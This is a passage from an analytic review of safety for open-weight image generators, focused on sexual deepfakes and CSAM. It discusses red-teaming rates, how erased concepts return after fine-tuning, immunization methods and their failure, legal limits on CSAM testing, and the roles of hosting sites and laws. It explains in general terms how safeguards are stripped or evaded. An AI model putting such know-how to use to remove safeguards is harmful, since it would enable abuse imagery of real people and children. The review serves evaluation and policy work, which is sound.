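| ESD | 35.8% | 27.3% | 54.2% | 20.0% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 31.3% | 18.1% | 44.1% | 18.7% |
| UCE | 28.9% | 22.9% | 32.7% | 18.0% |
| MACE | 20.1% | 10.1% | 23.9% | 17.7% |

All four methods worked much better on sexual content than on illegal activity, as SafeDiffusion-R1 did. MACE was the most effective, but it also lost a lot of detail in ordinary pictures when Yousaf and colleagues tested it.

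The pattern was different for privacy, where Stable Diffusion 3 Medium did worst, with a violation rate of 66%. Li and colleagues write that Stable Diffusion XL did best, but their table lists its rate as 33%, higher than Show-o's 26%. Privacy violations here include copying protected characters and logos, so these rates are weak evidence about NCII.

### Are newer models less safe?

Friedrich and colleagues compared 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. They used the same 10,000 prompts as in their training-data experiment, 90% of which were meant to produce unsafe images. The share of output that LlavaGuard classified as unsafe rose by about 6 percentage points with each later year of release.

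Newer models tended to produce more unsafe output, but not consistently. The rank correlation between release date and unsafe output was 0.58, where 1 would mean that every model did worse than all those released before it. A correlation that strong would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time. Hate and self-harm content rose most steeply, while nudity stayed flat. Friedrich and colleagues think this fits with developers filtering out sexual images and paying less attention to other categories.

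The researchers caution that the rise does not necessarily mean developers have weakened their safeguards. More capable models carry out unsafe requests more convincingly, while an old model may pass the test because it draws badly, for example by producing a red smear when asked for violence. The test is also broader than some companies' policies. The researchers sent the results to the models' developers before publication so the developers could review them and make fixes.

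Random variation is another reason to be cautious about small differences. Friedrich and colleagues ran one of their own models, trained without unsafe images, on the 10,000 prompts with different sets of starting noise. Its unsafe rate ranged from 11.4% to 19.9% with the same weights and prompts. Even without the lowest figure, which may be a copying error, the rate varied by as much as the trend changes in a year. Developers testing a fix should use the same several sets of noise before and after it.

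### Testing for images that are illegal to make

Unlike the other tests, red-teaming for CSAM may be a crime if the attack succeeds. In England and Wales, it is an offence to make an indecent "pseudo-photograph" of a child, and generating one counts as making it. Having a legitimate reason may be a defence to possessing such an image, but not to making one.

US federal law prohibits computer-generated images indistinguishable from a real child in a sexual situation, as well as obscene images of children more generally, but American courts have given some synthetic images constitutional protection. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) examines this difference between American and British law. A company with testers in both countries can't assume that what is lawful in one is lawful in the other.

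Friedrich and colleagues left out illegal content for legal reasons and warn against treating their results as evidence about it. Cinder's labellers classified potential CSAM, but Black Forest Labs doesn't explain the legal arrangements. Using a classifier to judge the images would spare people from seeing them, but the model would still have generated them.

Most researchers therefore need proxies. Creţu and colleagues used a harmless combination of concepts to stand in for the illegal one. A tester can also test separately whether a model generates adult nudity and whether it generates realistic children in ordinary scenes. A model that does both may be able to combine them, though fine-tuning may have suppressed the combination. Prompt filters are easier to test because the tester can check whether they block a request without generating an image, but this doesn't test the model itself.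 None of these proxies can prove that a model won't produce illegal images.

In November 2025, the UK government proposed legal protection for testers through an amendment to the bill that became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The amendment would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test models for this material. It would cover only named, authorised testers, so good faith alone would not be enough. Before generating anything, a British developer would need to confirm that the final provision is in force and covers its work. It is unclear whether ministers had authorised anyone by December 2026.

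In the US, the main federal statute offers a narrow defence to people who possess fewer than three images and promptly destroy them or report them to the police. The defence doesn't cover production, and it would be of little use in a test with thousands of prompts. There is no clear sign that American testers had broader federal protection by December 2026.

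## Do built-in safeguards survive fine-tuning by others?

Red-teaming usually tests the model that a developer is about to release, but many people run a version that someone else has fine-tuned. An illustrator who teaches a model a drawing style may weaken its safeguards without knowing it, while another person may fine-tune the model to remove them. A safeguard can survive unintentional weakening and still fail against a deliberate attempt to remove it, so the two cases need separate evidence.

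### Harmless pictures, unwanted results

Kim, Choi and colleagues gave an early account of the accident in *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024). They suppressed nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD or a similar method called SDD, then fine-tuned the model on one of three sets of anime-style pictures: Pokémon, *Naruto* characters, or drawings from Danbooru. They checked by hand that no picture openly showed exposed bodies, and used software to write harmless captions. They then ran prompts that tend to produce nudity. The table shows the share of images in which a detector found exposed body parts.

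| Safeguard | Before fine-tuning | After Pokémon | After Naruto | After Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 47.0% | 53.0% | 52.5% |
| ESD | 11.5% | 17.8% | 24.3% | 40.0% |
| SDD | 4.3% | 14.8% | 21.8% | 37.8% |

The unprotected model produced slightly less nudity after fine-tuning, so the protected models produced more because they were losing their protection, not because the new pictures taught them nudity. The 8.7-point rise that Friedrich and colleagues saw after safe fine-tuning is a different effect, since their models had no suppression to lose. Danbooru drawings, which Kim and colleagues chose as a borderline case, weakened the protection most, but even Pokémon pictures more than tripled SDD's failure rate.

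The team also fine-tuned FLUX.1 [dev] on the Pokémon pictures. When prompts asked for an artist's signature, one appeared in 3% of the original model's images and 25% of the fine-tuned model's, although no training picture had a signature. The fine-tuned model also produced more undressed figures, but the evidence for that is a handful of examples.

Two months earlier, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, had reported the same problem with several suppression methods. After they used ESD to suppress 100 celebrities, a face classifier recognised those people in 14% of the pictures meant to show them. Fine-tuning on other celebrities raised this to 95%. In a test of unsafe content, the failure rate rose from 55% to 84%. Suppressed concepts sometimes reappeared in response to unrelated prompts. One model that had lost the ability to draw cars produced a car when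 prompted for an aeroplane.

UCE, which calculates new cross-attention weights directly instead of training them, barely changed. Its rate for celebrities went from 0.1% to 0.4%. Its rate for unsafe content looked just as stable, going from 65% to 67%, but UCE had little protection to lose there because it already failed on about two-thirds of the prompts.

### Why suppressed concepts come back

The likely explanation is that suppression redirects the model's output without deleting the underlying concept. ESD trains the network to steer images away from nudity when the prompt contains the word "nudity", but much of what the network learned about drawing bodies stays in the weights. Further training then only has to undo the redirection, which is far easier than learning to draw a body from scratch.

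Kim and colleagues saved images every 200 steps and found that nudity returned before the pictures took on the anime style. A model that was simply learning from Pokémon images would be unlikely to produce nudity first, so the timing is consistent with fine-tuning undoing the safeguard.

The researchers had also stored the suppression and the later fine-tuning in separate LoRA files, so they could add or subtract each one. Subtracting the Pokémon file from the original model reduced nudity in its images, even when the prompt asked for it. The file had apparently encoded the opposite of the suppression along with the drawing style. In another test, they trained one file on five photographs of sneakers with the safeguard attached and a second file with it detached. The original, unprotected model produced harmful images 62% of the time with the first file added and 32% with the second.

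Suriyakumar and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this, using a much simpler, linear model. If suppression has completely removed a concept, fine-tuning moves the weights back towards it by at least

2√(1 − a) × √γ / (a × λ + 1 − a)

The value *a* comes from the mixing formula, where a value near 1 means the picture contains little noise. γ measures how much the fine-tuning changes overlap with the concept, and λ is the most that the new pictures vary in the directions that make up the concept. With a = 0.9, γ = 0.01 and λ = 1, the movement is at least 0.06. With λ = 0.1, it is at least 0.33. A tiny overlap can therefore have a large effect when the new pictures vary too little in those directions to hold the weights in place. Real image networks aren't linear, so the formula can't predict how much nudity fine-tuning on a set of Pokémon pictures will bring back.

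Later work supports the explanation only in part. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves some heads almost unchanged. When the researchers fine-tuned models in which concepts had been suppressed, these stable heads finished closer to their state in the original model than other heads did, as one would expect if the models were reverting to that state.

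They then built SHACE, which leaves the 30 most stable heads alone and stores the suppression elsewhere. They suppressed guns and fine-tuned the model on four photographs of a dog. Without protected heads, the share of test prompts that produced a gun rose from 0% to 34%. With SHACE, it rose from 0% to 6%. With 30 random heads protected, it rose from 2% to 4%, and with the 30 least stable heads protected, it rose from 0% to 4%. Protecting the most stable heads did better only against prompts designed to defeat the suppression, and most of that advantage existed before fine-tuning. Protecting some heads clearly helped, but the experiment gives little reason to think it matters which ones.

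### How often does it happen?

If every method merely redirected concepts in the same way, they should all fail together. They don't. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, fine-tuned models protected by 11 different methods on harmless data and gave each a robustness score:

robustness = 1 / (1 + e^Δ)

where Δ is the rise in harmful output. A score of 0.5 means no change, and a higher score means that the model became safer. Since harmful output runs from 0 to 100 in their formulas, one can work backwards from the score to the change in percentage points. These are the results after full fine-tuning on everyday photographs:

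| Method | Robustness score | Implied change in harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.980 | −3.9 points |
| UCE | 0.942 | −2.8 points |
| ESD | 0.684 | −0.8 points |
| STEREO | 0.383 | +0.5 points |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | +1.7 points |

Alam and colleagues describe "frequent breakdowns", which seems too strong for changes this small. The score makes them look larger, because a two-point rise is enough to lower it to 0.12. Fine-tuning with Hindi captions had a worse effect, raising AdvUnlearn's harmful output by about three points.

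Even so, the ranking shows that resistance to clever prompts doesn't predict resistance to fine-tuning. AdvUnlearn had stopped nearly every attack by prompt when Yousaf and colleagues tested it, yet it was among the worst here. RECE builds on UCE, and both held up well. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE is robust because its edit is confined to the cross-attention layers and maps the unwanted concept onto a more general one, such as a celebrity's name onto "a person".

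ESD became slightly safer in this test and much less safe in the two 2024 tests. The studies used different pictures, prompts and detectors, and nobody has worked out which of these explains the conflicting results. Fine-tuning on anime is probably riskier than fine-tuning on everyday photographs, since Kim and colleagues found that safeguards weakened more when the training pictures were closer to the suppressed concept.

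The type of fine-tuning also matters. In *SPQR*, LoRA training did the least harm, or tied for the least, with seven of the 11 methods. Kim and colleagues likewise saw almost no change when they trained a LoRA on a model with ESD in its main weights. Their bad LoRA results came from models whose suppression was itself a LoRA. These findings are mildly good news because most hobbyists train LoRAs.

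### Keeping the safeguard separate

Kim and colleagues' remedy, Modular LoRA, is simple:

1. Train the suppression as a LoRA file.
2. Detach it.
3. Fine-tune the original model on the new pictures, storing the result in a second LoRA file.
4. Attach both files.

final weights = original weights + safety LoRA + task LoRA

The second file is trained without the suppression in place, so it can't learn to cancel it. With ESD, the average rate of exposed body parts after fine-tuning was 6.1%, compared with 17.1% when the safety file stayed attached during training. With SDD, it was 1.8% instead of 29.1%. The model learned a new subject about as well as it did under full fine-tuning. Protection against a broader range of harmful content held up less well, with failures rising from 41.4% to 48.7% on average.

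Step 3 is a problem for open-weight releases because it needs the unprotected model. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers can keep that model private, but a developer that releases open weights would have to publish it. The best-tested remedy for safeguards lost by accident would then let anyone avoid them on purpose, simply by using the unprotected model. Kim and colleagues call the remedy an "intermediate solution".

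SHACE avoids this problem because the suppression stays in the main weights. It also survived two kinds of fine-tuning that its developers hadn't used to choose the heads, with 4% of prompts producing a gun after each. But a developer must apply such a method before release, so someone who downloads an existing model depends on what its developer did. Anyone who fine-tunes a model for, say, a children's app should rerun the safety tests on the finished version, even if every training picture was harmless. Standard quality scores won't reveal a loss of safety. In *SPQR*, image quality improved after fine-tuning for all 11 methods, including those that had become less safe.

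### When someone means to remove the safeguard

Researchers agree that a determined person with suitable images and modest computing power can restore suppressed content. Li, Xiong and colleagues, whose method did well against accidental restoration, acknowledge that neither SHACE nor other methods that change the weights can generally guarantee suppression once someone trains on the suppressed concept itself. In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) found that after ESD had suppressed an artist's style in a model, the model was essentially as easy to retrain on that style as an ordinary one.

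Creţu and colleagues found that filtering the training data doesn't solve this either. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) recommend filtering in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, a study of open-weight video generators, but accept the same limit.

### Can a developer make weights resist change?

Some researchers have tried to train models that are bad at learning a chosen concept, an approach they call immunization. The developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights until the simulated fine-tuning fails. IMMA, an early method for image models, works this way.

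Abdalla and colleagues tested IMMA and found that attempts to teach the model Van Gogh's style produced only noise. But the model had also become bad at learning harmless subjects, which defeats much of the purpose of releasing open weights.

Abdalla and colleagues' own method, GIFT, is meant to limit the damage by alternating between two kinds of training. On ordinary pictures, the model trains as usual to preserve its skills. On unwanted pictures, training adjusts the cross-attention weights to make the noise predictions worse and to push the network's internal signals towards random noise. They added the push towards random noise because a model can draw something badly while still holding the information needed to relearn it.

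Models with GIFT learned harmless objects much better than models with IMMA. A model with GIFT did not reproduce Van Gogh's style for about the first 600 steps of fine-tuning. After that, it began to copy the training pictures, but it still couldn't paint a new subject, such as a cat, in the same style. Fine-tuning on sexual images produced noisy or failed pictures at every check until the test ended at 2,500 steps.

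For sexual content, Abdalla and colleagues show sample pictures but don't report a failure rate. GIFT also handles only one concept at a time and needs a representative set of unwanted images, which a developer can't lawfully collect for CSAM. It may degrade safe pictures that resemble the unwanted ones, and its developers don't claim full immunity.

An independent test has since gone badly for three other methods. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, examined IMMA; MIMA, which covers several concepts at once; and CLAMP, whose developers designed it to withstand thousands of steps. They fine-tuned protected and unprotected copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on an artist's work and measured how closely each copy's pictures resembled the original art:

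protection = 100 × (unprotected similarity − protected similarity) / unprotected similarity

If the unprotected copy reaches a similarity of 0.50 and the protected one 0.40, the protection score is 20. A score of zero means the safeguard has no effect, and a negative score means the protected copy learned the style better than the unprotected one. Even unrelated pictures have some similarity, so a score of only 20 can still mean that the imitation failed.

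Li, Wang and colleagues first repeated the attack that each method's developers had prepared for, then tried variations of it. The table gives the results for one variation. The ranges cover five artists, or four groups of artists for MIMA.

| Method | Protection against the expected attack | Protection after one departure from it |
|---|---|---|
| IMMA | 17.6 to 23.6 | 0.8 to 5.1 |
| CLAMP | 18.4 to 40.1 | 1.2 to 23.8 |
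| MIMA | 15.6 to 25.6 | −7.1 to −2.3 |

CLAMP kept much of its protection for one artist but lost most of it for the other four. The researchers also retrained IMMA to account for some of the departures, but those departures still weakened it.

These methods offer little security at present because an attacker can use a different attack from the one the defender planned for. But the image tests covered only painting styles, and nudity might be harder or easier to keep out. The tests also didn't include GIFT, which doesn't simulate a particular attack. GIFT's results look better than IMMA's, but so far they come only from its own developers.

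### Is it worth raising the cost?

Black Forest Labs argues that safeguards can be useful even if they can be broken. It expects those in FLUX.2 to raise the "expertise, data, and compute barrier" for anyone who wants to add unsafe behaviour, though it hasn't measured by how much.

Kamachee and colleagues argue for such barriers in general. Many people who create NCII are teenagers, who may give up if it takes skill or effort. The researchers compare these barriers with measures against online piracy. In one study, making illegal copies harder to find increased legal sales by 11% to 14%, although anyone persistent could still find them.

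Their best evidence from image models comes from Stable Diffusion 2, whose training data was filtered. On a large model-sharing site, they found 0.49 explicit variants for every ordinary variant of Stable Diffusion 1, compared with 0.20 for version 2. Unlike a simple count, this ratio allows for version 2's lower popularity. It can't show that fewer people made explicit images, because those who wanted them could stay with version 1.

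The obvious reply is that only one person has to remove the safeguard. That person can share the modified copy, and everyone else needs only to download it. Kamachee and colleagues themselves describe a cycle in which people modify models, upload them again and build on one another's versions. The cost to each user is then roughly

cost per user = cost of removal / number of users + cost of finding and installing the copy

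If a better safeguard takes 1,000 hours to remove instead of 10, and 10,000 people use the modified model, the extra work comes to about six minutes per person. Someone must first be willing to put in the 1,000 hours, but a group can divide the work, and someone who expects to sell access has a reason to pay for it.

This reply is strong, but it depends on copies being easy to find and working well. Besides building in safeguards, Black Forest Labs expects hosting sites to remove malicious variants. Safeguards that are hard to remove also help more when models change often, because someone who has removed them from FLUX.2 still has to remove them from FLUX 3. When a model stays popular for years, as Stable Diffusion 1.5 has, people can keep using one modified copy for just as long.

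Making safeguards harder to remove helps protect against accidental removal and against people who would have to remove them themselves. The protection is weak when people can download a model that someone else has already modified, unless that copy is hard to find.

### What to measure

To test Black Forest Labs' claim, an independent tester could fine-tune a protected and an unprotected model of similar quality on the same lawful stand-in for prohibited content, and record how many images and how much computing time each needs to reach the same violation rate. The barrier is negligible if the protected model needs 1.2 times as much, but substantial if it needs 100 times as much. Developers don't seem to publish such figures. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports on ten popular open-weight video models and found none that mentioned safety tests under fine-tuning.

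Even if a safeguard proved hard to remove, that wouldn't answer the objection about sharing. To test that objection, researchers would have to follow models after release and record how soon a working modified copy appears in public, and what share of the people making prohibited images use a copy that somebody else modified. If a copy of even the best-protected model appears within a week and nearly all of these people use it, the safeguard has delayed them by only a week. Black Forest Labs is right if few working copies of well-protected models appear and people who want prohibited images stay with older models that produce less convincing ones.

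## What can licences, hosting platforms and laws do after release?

Once someone has stripped the safeguards from a model, the harm depends largely on how easily other people can find and use the modified copy. By then the developer can do little except enforce its licence. Hosting sites can delete files, and governments can punish people or require companies to act.

### From the developer to the victim

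Suppose a company uploads a general image model to Hugging Face, the largest hosting site for AI models. A stranger downloads it, fine-tunes it on pornography and uploads the variant to a second site. An app developer uses that variant to build a website where visitors can turn photographs of clothed people into nudes. A boy uses the website on a photograph of a classmate and sends the resulting image around their school.

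The company made its most important decisions before it uploaded anything, and can now only complain to others. Either hosting site can delete a file or ban an account. The website depends on payment firms, advertisers and a web host, any of which can cut it off. The police can pursue the boy and perhaps the app developer. The girl can ask other sites to take the picture down, but she probably doesn't know which model made it.

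In their study of video deepfakes, Kamachee and colleagues call developers and hosting sites the bottlenecks in this chain because there are far fewer of them than modifiers and users. Rules for those few companies are easier to enforce than rules for everyone else.

### What licences require

Onoma AI's terms for Illustrious v0.1 forbid harassment, illegal uses and offensive or controversial content "that violates ethical guidelines", though they don't specify any guidelines. Anyone who builds on the model must publish the result as open source and disclose their datasets and "merge recipes", which list the models they blended and in what proportions.

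That disclosure rule could help the next developer find out whether a variant was trained on explicit images. Hugging Face lists 280 fine-tuned versions and 32 merges of the early Illustrious release, but nobody seems to have counted how many comply. Onoma AI doesn't promise to check, and its terms state that it does "NOT take any actions" about generated images or possible variants.

The smallest FLUX.2 models are the easiest to run at home and have the loosest licence terms. Black Forest Labs released them under Apache 2.0, which doesn't require filters as the FLUX.2 [dev] licence does, and has no disclosure rule or list of forbidden uses.

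No developer of an open-weight image model appears to have sued anyone for making abusive pictures with it. A developer would first have to learn about the pictures and identify an anonymous user, then spend a lot of money for little return. The victim has a much stronger reason to sue but isn't a party to the licence. Kamachee and colleagues call usage terms "effectively unenforceable" for open weights, which is right about private users. A business that ignores a filter requirement is easier to sue because it can be identified and has assets. A breach also gives the developer grounds for asking a host to remove a variant.

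Hosts have occasionally relied on such terms themselves. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a Hugging Face co-founder deleted a voice model because the underlying software's terms forbade "political purposes", but similar models of Joe Biden stayed up.

Licence wording also seems a poor guide to how people use a model. Kamachee and colleagues compared ten families of open-weight video models by their share of search results in sexual and ordinary online communities:

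ratio = share of sexual results / share of ordinary results

A ratio above 1 means that a model is unusually popular for sexual content. On Reddit, Alibaba's Wan 2.x had 40.1% of the sexual results and 15.8% of the ordinary ones, a ratio of 2.5. Its licence doesn't mention NCII. Neither does Mochi 1's, but that model's ratio was only 0.05. Stable Video Diffusion's licence has a paragraph on NCII, but the model's ratio was 1.9. Ten model families are too few for a firm conclusion, and the searches counted all sexual content, most of which may be lawful.

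### Counting deepfake models

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted the downloadable model variants for depicting real people. They began with Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and collected every variant that its creator had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads since the site opened in November 2022. Four-fifths were LoRAs, and some creators reported training with as few as 20 photographs.

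The tag was often misleading. More than 1,000 of the variants had tags referring to Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

The researchers then hand-labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux from Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,100 depicted identifiable people, and 96% of those people were women. These variants made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion sample and 29% of the Flux sample. Uploads to Civitai had jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released the first Flux models. The timing is consistent with the concern that a better model attracts new misuse even when older ones are freely available, though it doesn't prove that Flux caused the rise.

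These figures don't measure how many abusive images people made. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and someone who downloaded a file might have used it to make thousands of images or none. Creators had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants "sexy" but fewer than 1% "nude" or "nsfw". The researchers suspect that many creators hid the purpose of their variants to stay within Civitai's rules. The count also excludes anything people shared privately.

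Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people from its site, but the ban did not cover what a model could make after someone downloaded it. A model's creator could comply by choosing a modest sample picture. Hugging Face's written policy was stricter. Hawkins and colleagues quote its rule against content published without the consent of the people it represents, and conclude that nearly 200 model variants they found there probably broke it.

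Civitai was more active against CSAM. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised to generate it, and removing five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no model variants on the site for making photorealistic pictures of minors. A host that looks for one kind of model can evidently keep it rare on its site, though people who want such models may trade them in private.

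### What payment firms achieved

In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced that it would ban models of real people. The Oxford Internet Institute welcomed the decision in *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, since the ban covered all of the roughly 35,000 model variants in its study. Civitai later deleted at least 50,000 models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

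Civitai gave uploaders some time before deleting their models, and its users organised to save copies. By July they had uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face under uninformative names such as "Test model", with a separate index for finding them.

That is about a tenth of what Civitai deleted. The rest may survive elsewhere, and people presumably saved the most popular models first, so misuse probably fell by much less than 90%. Still, anyone looking for one of these models now had to know about the index, when before they could search Civitai by name. Kamachee and colleagues expect this kind of obstacle to discourage teenagers and casual users.

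Hugging Face responded slowly. The news site Transformer sent it a list of models, including one that made sexual pictures of an actress with a teenage appearance and had been up for almost five months. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Hugging Face removed some of the models but left others, and didn't ban the most prolific uploaders. A Hugging Face spokeswoman said staff were "always working on identifying content" that broke the guidelines, and asked people to report it.

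Relying on reports works badly when file names are meaningless. But Civitai identifies each file by a hash, and researchers at the University of Zurich had a list of the deleted models' hashes. Hugging Face could have compared the hashes of its files with that list and found every unaltered copy without generating a picture.

### Tools that run in a browser

Running a downloaded model requires a suitable computer and some setup. Hugging Face also offers Spaces, small apps that run in a browser and need no installation. The site had about 1.5 million of them in July 2026. Developers write the code for Spaces, but Hugging Face provides the infrastructure, so it has more control over a Space than over a file that people have downloaded.

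Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, investigated Spaces for the European nonprofit AI Forensics. They did three studies.

In the first, the researchers looked for safeguards. They collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of task and used a language model to read the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% showed any sign of checking their output, and none checked prompts or uploaded pictures. Most of those with a check used Stable Diffusion's original safety filter.

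Because a model's built-in safeguards could make a Space safe even without a filter, the second study tested the models behind nine of the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces. The researchers gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and an undisguised request to undress her. Seven of the nine complied.

Nine models are too few to estimate a failure rate for the whole site, and the researchers reported only one prompt. But the models were among the most prominent in their category, and the prompt was the most obvious one to test. Any developer who had tried it before release would have seen the problem.

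In the third study, Bouchaud and Semenzin examined what people wanted from such tools. They set up their own image-editing Spaces, without any sexual branding, and recorded what visitors submitted over a week. The Spaces always returned an error instead of generating anything. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 submissions in 33 languages, which a vision-language model sorted into categories.

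| Kind of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 790 |
| Undressing or sexualising the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

Women were the targets of 95% of the requests to undress or sexualise someone. Recognisable public figures accounted for only 3.6% of requests.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound because they didn't advertise their Spaces for sexual use, but I doubt that it is. People with ordinary requests can use any mainstream editor, while people whose requests ChatGPT or Gemini has refused have a reason to try an unknown tool. Someone who gets an error may also reword the request and try again, and removing duplicates wouldn't catch the reworded version. To protect privacy, the researchers recorded nothing that could identify visitors, so they can't tell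 whether 790 sexual requests came from 700 people or 70. It is also unclear how many of the pictures showed real people. The researchers checked some of the automatic labels by hand but give no error rate.

Despite these doubts, the study is good evidence of demand. In one week, unknown tools that never worked received hundreds of requests to undress or sexualise someone.

### Hugging Face's reply

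AI Forensics showed Hugging Face the findings before publishing them. The company did not answer many of WIRED's questions, but some pages promoting undressing services disappeared after the magazine got in touch.

On July 30, 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive. Her letter cites reports that the company had acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers of image-editing tools and had said it couldn't technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. She asked for details by August 20. The company doesn't appear to have published an answer.

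Hugging Face's technical objection has some force, because each Space is a separate program with its own code and no single filter would fit them all. But a host can test a Space from the outside, as a visitor would. By August 5 the team behind AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) had built a prototype that did this automatically and identified Spaces able to produce NCII. The project page doesn't give an error rate. Hugging Face could still run such a test on its most popular Spaces and ask developers to fix any that fail.

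Hugging Face has since offered authors a classifier that reads an image-editing prompt and estimates the risk that carrying it out would sexualise someone (*Model Card for NCII-Light-Guard v0.1*). It has 270 million weights, which makes it small enough to add to almost any demo.

The classifier scored an F1 of about 0.92 on test prompts similar to its training data. Its accuracy was 99%, but labelling every prompt safe would have scored 93%, because only 70 of the 971 test prompts were risky. It was trained mainly on English, although the requests that AI Forensics collected came in 33 languages. It doesn't analyse the image, and its results vary with the gender of the person in the prompt.

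Large open-weight language models refused to write examples of risky prompts for the training data, so the developers used a version of Grok instead. The finished classifier had 28 downloads in the month shown on its page. It will have little effect unless Hugging Face requires or installs it, since an author who wants sexual traffic has no reason to add it.

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Nvidia has bought Hugging Face, and questions how the platform applies its content policy to language models whose safeguards people have removed. Nvidia publishes its own open-weight image models, so a single group that can afford moderation now develops such models and runs the main site that distributes them.

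### What the law covers in December 2026

In June 2026 the European Parliament approved an amendment to the EU's AI Act banning AI systems that undress people. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, the ban covers systems designed to make NCII, systems without reasonable safeguards against it, and systems that make CSAM. When they wrote in July, the Council, which represents national governments, still had to adopt the amendment formally. The ban was due to apply from December 2, 2026. If it did, it is only days old, and no court has settled what counts as a reasonable safeguard.

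The hardest question is whether the ban covers a developer who publishes only weights. The AI Act distinguishes a model from a system, and a model becomes part of a system when someone adds components such as a user interface. The ban therefore applies much more clearly to an image-editing Space than to a file of weights. Releasing the software for free doesn't avoid the ban, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to prohibited practices. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* also warns that such exemptions have limits.

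The EU's Digital Services Act separately protects hosts from liability for illegal material that users store with them, provided they don't know about it and act quickly once they do. Hugging Face's model card describes the new rules as a duty on "deployers", which would mostly mean people who publish Spaces. A regulator might answer that a company supplying the computing power is doing more than storing files. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) presents the ban as missing the point because the tools are upstream of the apps, which may prove true of weights but probably not of Spaces.

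Bouchaud and Semenzin write that the ban also targets users. However, the AI Act's duties on deployers don't apply to individuals who use a system for purely personal purposes, so criminal law will probably have to deal with those users. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making sexual deepfakes and then sharing them with the public. It doesn't require them to punish someone who makes a deepfake but keeps it private.

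Before the ban, France's children's commissioner, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings on Hugging Face to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and the police reporting service Pharos (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

British law covers more stages, from making the tool to sharing the image. Making or sharing a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent is an offence in England and Wales. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool designed to produce CSAM. This offence is aimed at people who modify a model for that purpose, and a general model wouldn't be covered merely because somebody could misuse it. Parliament has also passed a ban on distributing tools for making non-consensual sexual images of adults, but it was still awaiting implementation in June, according to Transformer's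 *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*. It is unclear whether the ban has come into force since.

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, including a realistic fake. Since May 2026, sites that host users' content must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act doesn't cover the tools used to make these images. If somebody posts a nude deepfake as the sample picture for a LoRA, the victim can have the picture removed, but the Act doesn't require the site to delete the LoRA.

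Some states go further, and Kamachee and colleagues cite Arkansas as an example. Its Act 827 of 2025 lets the state's attorney general sue a developer or provider of image-generation technology if someone used the technology to make a deepfake and it lacked "reasonable safeguards".

| Law | Developer of a general model | Host | Person who modifies a model | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban | Likely if it offers a working system; doubtful for weights alone | Doubtful for stored files; possible for Spaces | Yes, if they offer a working system | Businesses; probably not private individuals |
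| UK offences covering tools | Only if it made the model for that purpose | Probably only if it knows and does nothing | Yes | For possessing a CSAM tool; other offences cover making images |
| Take It Down Act | No | Must remove images, not models | Only for images they publish | For publishing or threatening to, not for making |
| Arkansas Act 827 | Yes, without reasonable safeguards | Possibly, as a provider | Possibly, as a developer | Not under this provision |

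Most of these laws therefore pose little legal risk to the developer of a general model, even if it publishes the weights without safeguards. Arkansas's law is the clearest exception.

### The objections from open-source developers

Open-source developers can argue that it is unfair to hold the publisher of a general tool responsible for what strangers do with it. A large company can afford lawyers and outside testers, but a student who releases an anime model can't. Kamachee and colleagues accept part of this argument. Among other measures, they recommend staged release, in which a developer first offers a model through its own service, watches how people misuse it, and then publishes the weights, but they acknowledge that this is harder for academics and small firms. A requirement for "reasonable" safeguards could be less demanding for a student than for Alibaba, but it would help if the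 law made this explicit.

Another objection is that hosts will remove too much. The deleted Civitai models included two of Vladimir Putin, which somebody might have used for satire, and the Xi Jinping case shows that a host may apply its rules unevenly to political speech. This is a good reason to keep the rules narrow. Bouchaud and Semenzin object only to intimate pictures of real people who haven't consented, not to pornography in general. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosts ask for evidence of consent before accepting a model of a real person. That would protect private individuals well, but it would also block satire unless hosts made an exception for non-sexual pictures of public figures.

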